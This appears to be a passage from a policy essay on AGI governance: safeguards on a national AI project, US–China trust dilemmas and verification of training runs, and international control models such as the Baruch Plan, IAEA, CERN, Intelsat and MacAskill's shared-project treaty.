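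The Trump administration's interest in taking stakes in AI companies upset the usual political alignments. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accused Republicans of hypocrisy, while the billionaire Michael Bloomberg warned that Trump's plan would make George Orwell blush (Roytburg, 2026, *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make ‘George Orwell*). Altman suggested that all the leading AI companies give the government 5 percent (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Nathan Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI billionaires are open to public stakes because they expect favorable policies worth more than the shares. It was unclear how far the talks had gone. Thierer cited reports of preliminary discussions with companies including Anthropic, but in July PYMNTS's *Anthropic,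 White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

### Safeguards for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse offers a detailed plan for making a government project safer, but takes no position on whether there should be one. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to forbid the training or internal use of a model. Before each major stage, the project's engineers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that going ahead was safe. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people.

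Staff who disagreed with their managers could take their case anonymously to a review panel through a representative. A special inspector general could audit the project, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage.

These safeguards mainly address accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the plan's scope, apart from recommending that the project prepare for a coup attempt by its own members. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe but would stay out of strategic decisions about its use. A reliable, obedient model could pass every safety check and still be used to investigate the opposition's donors if a president ordered it.

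Forethought suggests more direct limits on the project's power. The law could forbid the project to lobby, buy advertising or invest in media companies. It could also restrict the project to the first stage of training and to safety testing. Finally, it could require the project to share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them.

Somebody would have to enforce all this against the government that ran the project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes choosing the board's members much as the government chooses those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In June 2025 Trump dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson, although the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A president might also dismiss an inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the required 30 days'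 notice. A federal judge ruled in September that this was illegal but did not reinstate them.

Safeguards also have to survive a change of government. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) warns that new leaders inherit their predecessors' safeguards and may undermine them openly or covertly. Clear rules and repeatable checks help outsiders catch abuses, but they also let an insider study what the checks will miss. For instance, a president who knew that auditors reviewed only new models could misuse an old one.

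Congress could cut off the project's money, but only if its members knew about the abuse and were willing to confront the president. The private companies in Forethought's design would have a stronger motive to speak up, because they would lose business if the project stopped sharing its models. They would also have AI nearly as good as the project's and engineers who could recognize a violation. This is probably the most promising form of enforcement, since it doesn't depend on officials the president can dismiss. Enforcement by the companies would work only while their models stayed close to the project's best, so the duty to share would have to begin before the project pulled ahead.

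## Would rivals rather cooperate than race, and how could they check each other?

Most safeguards on a national AI project take time, and a government that fears losing a race will be tempted to skip them. If the United States and China could each trust the other to hold back, both would have less reason to rush, work in secret or put the project under one command. Whether they would want to hold back depends on what each expects to gain by racing.

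### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, using only assumptions that the race's supporters already accept. The first is that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive military advantage. The gain in military power would have to be sudden, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

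Katzke and Futerman argue that if Chinese leaders learned that an American project was a few months from making China's nuclear weapons useless, those leaders would have good reason to stop it. They might hack the data centers or hit them with conventional missiles, and gamble that the United States would not start a nuclear war in response.

The United States could avoid this danger in three cases, each with its own problem. If China does not grasp what superintelligence means, there is no Chinese project to race against. If the Americans try to hide their project, China could still watch for the construction, the power use and the movements of researchers. If China expects to win, the race is too close for either side to spare time for safety. Better American security would keep Chinese spies from stealing the work and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason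 to attack.

The sudden leap would also leave very little time to learn how to control the system, and nobody could stop a system that could defeat every army. Even if the United States avoided both war and loss of control, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower their own country.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that war would break out. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. They also worry that a race could help turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war.

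Katzke and Futerman also dismiss the first way out too quickly. A government that assumes the worst, as Commissioner Kuiken does, can race against a rival that has not started. If China paid little attention until it was too late, the United States could win without a war but would still face the other two dangers.

### Two kinds of dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In the standard story, police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other stays quiet. So they betray each other, and both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

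A trust dilemma is more like two hunters who can catch a deer only if they work together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who stays. A hunter leaves only out of fear that the other will leave first. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence puts countries in this position, and they illustrate it with made-up payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
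|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

The table in their paper matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair. In the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, a country that held back alone would get 2 and one that raced alone would get 0. Holding back would then always be best, so there would be no dilemma.

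Suppose American leaders think China will hold back with probability *p*. On average, holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 10*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 1/9. The United States should therefore hold back if its leaders see at least a one-in-nine chance, or about 11 percent, that China will too.

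That low threshold depends on racing alone being worth 2. If racing alone is worth *T*, the threshold becomes 1/(11 − *T*). At *T* = 10, the United States would have to be certain of China's restraint before cooperating. Above 10, racing is better whatever China does, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

The threshold also depends on how bad it is to hold back while the other side races. Katzke and Futerman say that a country at a rival's mercy is in one of the worst situations possible, yet the payoff for holding back alone in their table is only one point lower than for a race. The last column below lowers that payoff from 0 to −10.

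| Value of racing alone (*T*) | Trust needed if holding back alone is worth 0 | Trust needed if holding back alone is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 58% |
| 5 | 17% | 69% |
| 8 | 33% | 85% |
| 9 | 50% | 92% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Another example in the paper is even more demanding. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States stops, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would stop only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build one.

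The argument that both sides would prefer mutual restraint is stronger than the argument that they need only a little trust. Katzke and Futerman are right that checks don't have to be perfect, but they may have to be very good.

The payoffs also treat each country as a single person. Citizens would lose if a race gave their leader unchecked power, but the leader might count that as a gain. A president who wanted to stay in office forever could rate racing alone above 10 even if nearly everyone else rated it at 2. In that case, even complete information about China would not make restraint attractive to the president, though it would help legislators who wanted to argue for restraint.

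### What inspectors would have to find

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned germ weapons but had no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest germ weapons program in history. Ken Alibek, who helped run the program and later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too, which is the kind of suspicion that makes cooperation fail in a trust dilemma.

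Inspections could reduce such suspicion. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China is racing in secret, and inspections would catch a secret project 80 percent of the time. If inspectors find nothing, the chance that China is holding back rises to 83 percent. That is enough for several rows of the table, but Katzke and Futerman's example requires 90 percent, and inspections would have to catch about 89 percent of secret projects to reach it.

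According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must both check that known data centers are doing what their owners say and make sure there are no hidden ones.

New chips are the easiest part to check because so few companies can produce them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, three companies make the memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore expect that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center. Chips could also help prove their location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes timing how quickly a chip answers trusted servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers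 a server in Frankfurt within two thousandths of a second cannot be in Shenzhen. This method is much less intrusive than an inspection, but it is also much newer.

Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. But it had located the data centers for only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the other 4.5 million to an owner, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for.

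A data center with 10,000 H100s (Nvidia AI chips released in 2022) uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. One program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

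Electricity records are of limited use for finding hidden data centers, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night, and some of them use up to 500 megawatts. A government could also disguise a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, although the largest would be hard to conceal.

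How much this matters depends on what the agreement bans. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its rated speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A hidden site with 10,000 of them could reach 10²⁵ operations, the training limit in one proposal, in about a month. Reaching 10²⁷, the limit in two others, would take that site about eight years, but a site with 100,000 chips could get there in less than ten months. A strict limit is therefore much easier to break in secret than a loose one. As algorithms improve, the limit would have to fall to prevent the same dangerous abilities, which would make enforcement harder every year.

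*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also points out that researchers at a small secret site could discover better training methods, which inspectors might be able to keep out of the large data centers they monitor but not out of secret ones.

### Checking a training run

Once inspectors know about a data center, they need to find out what its chips are doing. They could work somewhat like auditors, who recheck a sample of a company's invoices and check that the total matches its bank balance. The operator would declare each training run and keep records of it. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts on computers that both sides trusted and compare the results. They would also use power meters to estimate the site's total computing and see whether the declared work accounted for all of it.

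Baker and colleagues describe two other technical methods. Security features built into chips could log the chips' activity, and devices on the cables between chips could compare the data passing through with what the operator declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the link between a whole data center and the outside world, so inspectors would not have to deal with every server.

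Whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying could add to all of these. They need little new technology, so they could start soonest, but they work only if someone talks or a spy happens to find evidence. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. They think six largely independent methods could eventually give states real confidence that their rivals are complying, but many of the devices needed do not exist yet.

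### The risk of letting inspectors in

Inspectors who learn enough to catch cheating may also learn enough to steal or attack. A device that reads everything passing between chips could copy a model's weights, and an attacker could use a complete list of data centers to choose targets. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to build trust often reveal too much to be safe.

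Negotiators have sometimes found a way to reveal only one fact. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. They could X-ray part of a missile container leaving the factory to check that it did not hold a banned missile, without seeing the rest of the design. Baker and colleagues want something similar for AI. Both countries would examine the monitoring devices beforehand. The devices would then report whether a training run followed the rules, but would not pass on the model or data.

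They also warn that some versions could let whoever controls the monitoring disable other people's chips, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Monitoring could concentrate power at home as well. To prove to China that American companies were complying, the American government would need to know about every large data center and what it was doing. The same information would make it easier for a president to pressure a company, unless the law limited its use to inspections.

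### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman accept that countries could not control military AI in general, because it is too much like civilian AI and both are spreading everywhere. They expect control of superintelligence to work better. A project to build it, they argue, would be easy to tell from most civilian AI work, and a ban would not disrupt the economy because nobody would be using it yet. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, repeats this claim.

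The part about size is mostly right, since the largest data centers are hard to miss. But companies that sell products or advertising to the public are also trying to build superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues note that Altman has said OpenAI is now aiming for it, that Meta has set up a lab to pursue it, and that Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main goal. A satellite photograph of a huge data center can't show whether it is being used for a superintelligence project or for the next version of a commercial chatbot, and the two might be the same project.

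Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping military AI out of the data centers that train the most advanced models, so that inspectors would see fewer military secrets. This would make inspections safer but would not show whether a commercial model was about to cross the line. In a footnote, they concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

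An agreement would therefore have to limit something inspectors could measure, such as the size of a training run. That limit would restrict commercial AI too, so rivals would give up more by restraining themselves than Katzke and Futerman assume. The agreement could still be worthwhile, but companies would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

### What the United States and China have done

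The evidence about China's intentions is mixed. Rendall and colleagues see none of the strict secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and note that Chinese leaders do not talk publicly as though they were racing to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says almost all talk of such a race comes from people connected with the United States. American policy has also been inconsistent, since Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions.

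This is reasonable evidence that China is not racing openly. It is much weaker evidence against a secret project, which would be designed to leave the same public record. The reported limits on travel by Chinese AI researchers could be a sign of such secrecy, or just an attempt to stop rivals from hiring them.

According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), the two governments held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At the summit, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

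The White House called the US-China dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but the Chinese government called it an "AI" dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both statements, explains that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The White House's name for the dialogue therefore doesn't prove that the two countries agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) says that the summit left the two countries' competition over technology unresolved.

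Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this promise. The United States had tightened its limits on chip sales to China just before the meeting.

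None of these reported commitments limits how powerful a model either country may build. But an incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, and small agreements sometimes lead to larger ones. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline. Less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, though the arms race continued for another quarter of a century.

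### Could the labs agree among themselves?

AI companies could try to slow down without waiting for a treaty. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The labs could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. The suggested metric was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

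Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate and published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behavior. A lab could then stay below the limit and still build a much more capable system.

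Competitors who agree to slow down may break the law. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and good intentions are a weak defense. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids could lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978.

In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption, most opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators.

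The worry about antitrust law is reasonable, since an agreement to delay products could also protect the largest labs' profits. But if officials could withdraw an antitrust waiver at will, they would gain another way to pressure the companies. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid both problems, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. But neither a law nor a waiver would bind Chinese labs such as Moonshot.

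### The case for racing or deterrence

The case for racing is strongest when rivals can't reliably inspect each other. If China could hide 100,000 chips, the United States might stop work and discover too late that China had not. A large American lead would give some protection against this. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States could use part of its lead to slow down and make its AI safe, and that it would offer China a deal once it was clearly going to win. Amadori and colleagues quote his terms, under which China would get a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and would accept limits on the spread of the technology.

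A country that expects to lose the race has good reason to accept such an offer, but also to attack before the winner is ready, as in the first part of the Manhattan Trap. Rendall and colleagues add that a government will give up lead time for safety only if it wants safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that countries can prevent a takeover by threatening to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI. Countries would start with spying and hacking, and might go as far as bombing data centers. This kind of deterrence would not require them to make a deal, trust each other or let inspectors in. If it worked, it would also prevent any one government from gaining a monopoly on the strongest AI.

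Rendall and colleagues doubt that hacking would stop a project for long, and find it hard to imagine either country bombing the other's data centers before the danger was obvious. Each side would also need to know when its rival was getting close. Deterrence therefore needs much of the same information as a treaty, but spies would have to collect it. Countries that feared sabotage would probably hide their projects better and put them under military guard, which would make the projects harder for their own legislatures to oversee.

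Deterrence and treaties can also work together. Katzke and Futerman think fear of conflict might be enough to enforce an agreement. The agreement would not require the United States to give up its general lead in technology, which they distinguish from a race to superintelligence. But China may not see the difference, especially when Washington restricts the chips that Chinese companies need.

The United States could also offer to loosen those restrictions, selling China more chips if inspectors could check where they were and how they were being used. Baker and colleagues argue that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some blanket bans. China could still use other chips for a secret project, so the arrangement would at first prove little about whether it was developing superintelligence. But inspectors could learn which methods worked while mistakes would still do fairly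 little harm.

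## What kind of international body could share control?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, somebody would have to run the agreement. This might be a small office that sends inspectors to data centers, or an organization that builds the most advanced AI itself and can stop everyone else from building it. A stronger body could restrain governments better, but whoever controlled it would have more power to abuse.

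Most proposals copy one of four models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants that it does not own. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to the governments that pay for it. Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites and gave its members votes in proportion to their use of it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AI to regulated companies in which people and governments around the world could buy shares.

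| Model for AI | Who would own the AI? | Who would vote? | Who would hold the weights? | How could a member leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate (IAEA) | Companies and states, as now | Governments, but only on inspections | The developers | By giving notice, and it would keep its AI |
| Joint laboratory (CERN) | The member governments together | Governments, with one vote each | The laboratory | By giving notice, and it would lose access |
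| Joint enterprise (Intelsat) | The members that invest | Governments, by size of stake | The enterprise, perhaps with the key split among members | By giving up its stake |
| Open shareholding (Bostrom) | Shareholders worldwide | Shareholders, by number and type of share | The company | By selling its shares |

### What rivals refused in 1946

American officials began by proposing one of the most ambitious forms of international control. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, endorsed a plan based on the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's ideas, in which an international authority would own or run every mine and plant that could contribute to an atomic bomb. This would make inspection easier, because anyone else who ran such a plant would obviously be breaking the rules.

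Bernard Baruch, an adviser to presidents, presented the plan to the United Nations on June 14. He had added a section on punishing countries that broke the agreement. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto the Council's decisions, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a violator. In his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reprints, he promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

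Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, a ban first and checks afterward. He also refused to give up the veto. Under his plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Under Baruch's, the Soviets would have opened their mines and plants to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs. Neither government would go first, and according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither showed any sign of changing its position in the next six months.

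At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but he wanted it under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

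In one way, AI is easier to negotiate over than the atomic bomb was in 1946. The United States already had the bomb, so the Soviet Union would have had to accept an American lead or trust the Americans to give it up. Today the United States and China both have strong AI developers, and neither country has an AI that can defeat the other. They could still agree on limits before either has a decisive advantage to give up. They would lose that opportunity once one of them pulled far ahead.

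### Inspectors who own nothing

In 1957, governments set up a much weaker body, the IAEA. It leaves reactors and uranium with their owners and checks that nobody diverts the material to weapons. Its board of 35 governments can report a violator to the Security Council, but the permanent members kept the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

A similar agency for AI would never need a frontier model of its own, so its director could not use one to seize power. This is its great advantage over the other designs. It could check chips and training runs with the methods that Baker and colleagues describe, and countries would give up little besides some secrecy.

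A body modeled on the IAEA would also share its weaknesses. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, while the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France accept only the inspections they volunteer for. An AI treaty with the same exemption for leading powers would not require inspections in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Members can also leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

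Even perfect inspections would do little to protect people from their own government's abuse of AI. Inspectors could confirm that every training run in a country stayed below the limit while its police used permitted models to track dissidents. Inspections could reduce the fear that drives countries to race, and so weaken one motive for secrecy and central control, but they would not restrain a ruler who had other motives.

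### A laboratory that everyone shares

Twelve European governments founded CERN in 1954 to build machines that few of them could afford alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the council. The founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and the other members had no reason to fear what it might do with particle physics while it was outside.

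Openness works for physics, but a laboratory that published a dangerous model's weights would also give them to criminals and armies. Bostrom doubts that a laboratory could keep such secrets if its staff came from all over the world and some had diplomatic protection. He also doubts that it could work as fast as a company. It would be hard to persuade the US government to accept equal votes, because the United States has most of the leading developers but would have no more say than Estonia.

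A joint laboratory would not end a race by itself either, because its members and any country outside it could still run their own projects. Making it the only developer of frontier AI would require a treaty banning other frontier projects, and Bostrom sees little political will for that.

### How Intelsat shared control

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that satellites are a better comparison than physics, because they were both a business and a matter of national prestige and security. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President John F. Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. One answer was a global satellite network, since the United States was already ahead in that technology. The telephone company AT&T planned its own network, but officials expected that network to serve mainly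 rich countries. Kennedy wanted to reach developing countries too, partly to keep them from becoming communist.

In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three of its 15 directors appointed by the president. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat. COMSAT managed Intelsat's system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

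Members had votes in proportion to their expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. According to Forethought, the United States started with 60.1 percent. New members could get at most 17 percent in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, but the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because reducing 60.1 percent by 17 percent leaves just under 50. A starting share of 61 percent would leave 50.6.

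The allies still had some influence. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If a dispute about the budget, contracts or launches lasted more than 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

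The United States later gave up its majority. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its votes at 40 percent, and COMSAT lost management of the system after a transition that lasted until 1979. American negotiators had expected something like this. They had promised to renegotiate later in exchange for control during the first few years, when members would choose the type of satellite. The members privatized Intelsat in 2001, after competitors had taken much of its business and the Cold War had ended.

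This is the best evidence that a leading power will share a valuable technology and later accept a smaller role. But the United States gained from sharing, because a global network needed ground stations in other countries. It also risked little. Its armed forces had their own secret satellites, and its export rules limited what Intelsat could learn about them. When the American share fell to 40 percent, no other member could use Intelsat to threaten the United States. An American president who expected AGI to decide the next war would be giving up much more by sharing it. Forethought accepts that the United States might refuse a similar bargain if it expected its lead to grow.

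### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, turned the satellite model into a draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Nine democracies would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the chips but would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants China to be able to join later. Other countries and large companies could buy stakes.

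Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project unless the project gave permission. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He wants the project to be so far ahead that it could pause for a few months at a dangerous point without anyone catching up.

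Countries that stayed out but respected the training limit would count as "in good standing". They would get part of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade. This would put heavy pressure on China, which would have to choose between joining a US-dominated project and building everything without it.

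MacAskill hopes the United States would join to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten it. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. He admits that governments are far from considering such threats now, but thinks they would see them differently if they expected AGI soon. The threats might also come too late, because a Dutch embargo would do less harm to an American project that already had enough chips.

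MacAskill is not strongly committed to the plan. In a footnote to a repost of *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) writes that he has become more hesitant about it since the first draft. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that companies would make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Forethought does not plan to continue the work.

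### Counting the votes

The original proposal gives the United States 52 percent of the project's shares. The other eight founders would have 15 percent between them. Countries in good standing would get 10 percent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, which company to hire and what values to train into the AI, would need two thirds. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The eight other founders have 15 between them, so they could provide just enough if they all agreed.

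The other members would together hold only 48 percent of the votes, so they could not act without the United States. They would also find it hard to block a major decision the United States supported, because that would take more than a third of all votes, or about 70 percent of the other members' votes.

Some shares would not carry a vote, though, which could change the result. Companies could buy shares but not vote with them. Later investors would buy their shares in stages, so many of those shares would have no owner at first. MacAskill also does not make clear whether countries in good standing could vote with their shares. The table includes only the votes that members could cast.

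| Shares that carry votes | Total votes | US share of votes | Extra points the US would need for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except those of countries in good standing | 90 | 58% | 8 |
| All except the later investors' shares | 77 | 68% | None |

In the last row, the United States would have two thirds of the votes by itself. That row could describe the project's first years, when the project might set the AI's values.

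MacAskill's main text would prevent this by also requiring two thirds of the founders, counted equally, to approve a major decision. The United States would need five of the other eight, and any four founders could block the decision. But his draft treaty leaves out this rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under the treaty, China could buy 15 percent of the shares, and the United States and China could then overrule all eight other founders.

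The requirement for the founders' approval is therefore a much stronger check than the two-thirds vote. A government negotiating to join such a project should care more about the approval requirement than about an extra percentage point or two of the shares.

### What stops the host from taking over?

Voting rules cannot preserve shared control if the host country sends soldiers to the data center. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States, and an American company would probably run them.

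The United States has broken a similar promise before. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would continue "full cooperation" on atomic energy after the war unless both decided to end it. Congress ended that cooperation in 1946 anyway, and Britain had to build its own bomb. A formal treaty would be somewhat stronger, but Bostrom points out that American courts follow a later act of Congress when it conflicts with a treaty.

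The planners of 1946 wanted to solve this problem by spreading the atomic plants around the world so that no country had many more than the others. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that if one country seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know what it intended, and the others could use the plants on their own territory to respond. Baruch thought a country that seized a plant could produce a bomb within 12 months, which would have left the others time to act. A government that seized a data center could start using the models the same day, if the staff cooperated or the models could run without them.

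MacAskill suggests giving the leaders of all the founding countries access to switches that could shut down the data centers, but he doubts that the United States would accept this. Alternatively, each founder could own a share of the chips and destroy its share if another member broke the agreement. The United States would still have half of the chips, which might be enough to finish the work.

Bostrom describes a version that gives no single country a veto. Suppose nine countries each kept sending a coded message to every data center, and the chips stopped when fewer than four messages arrived. The project would then halt only if at least six countries stopped sending. The switch would have to be built into the chips, because a government that controlled the building could rewire anything else.

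The founders could also encrypt the model's weights and divide the key among the members. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two members should be able to recover it. The designer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each member one point on it. One member gets (1, 10) and another gets (2, 13). Only one straight line passes through both points, so together they can work out where it crosses the axis. A member with a single point learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. To require six members out of nine, the designer uses a curve that takes six points to identify. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

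Dividing the key this way would give the other founders more power than their votes do. Any six of them could unlock the weights without the United States, and half the computers would be on their territory. American negotiators would probably ask for a key that always required their piece.

A divided key protects the weights only while they are in storage. The project has to unlock a model to run it, and whoever controls the machines then may be able to copy it. Chips that keep the weights encrypted while the model runs could help, but the members would have to trust the chips' designers, who are mostly American. Divided custody is therefore better at preventing the secret theft of stored weights than the open seizure of a working data center.

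### Shares in place of seats

Bostrom's proposal needs no treaty. He imagines AGI Corp, a company headquartered in the United States that sells shares to the public worldwide. Governments, including China's, could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The American government would still regulate the company and could forbid it to release an unsafe model, but would promise not to nationalize it or impose confiscatory taxes. The company would keep some of its data centers abroad. Several such companies could also compete. Bostrom describes the present industry as an imperfect version of his model, so governments could start on it now.

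The plan relies on self-interest. If wealthy and powerful people in many countries owned shares, they would object if a government tried to seize the company. Rivals who could share in the profits might also feel less need to race. Bostrom claims only that China might pursue its own projects a little less urgently, not that it would give them up.

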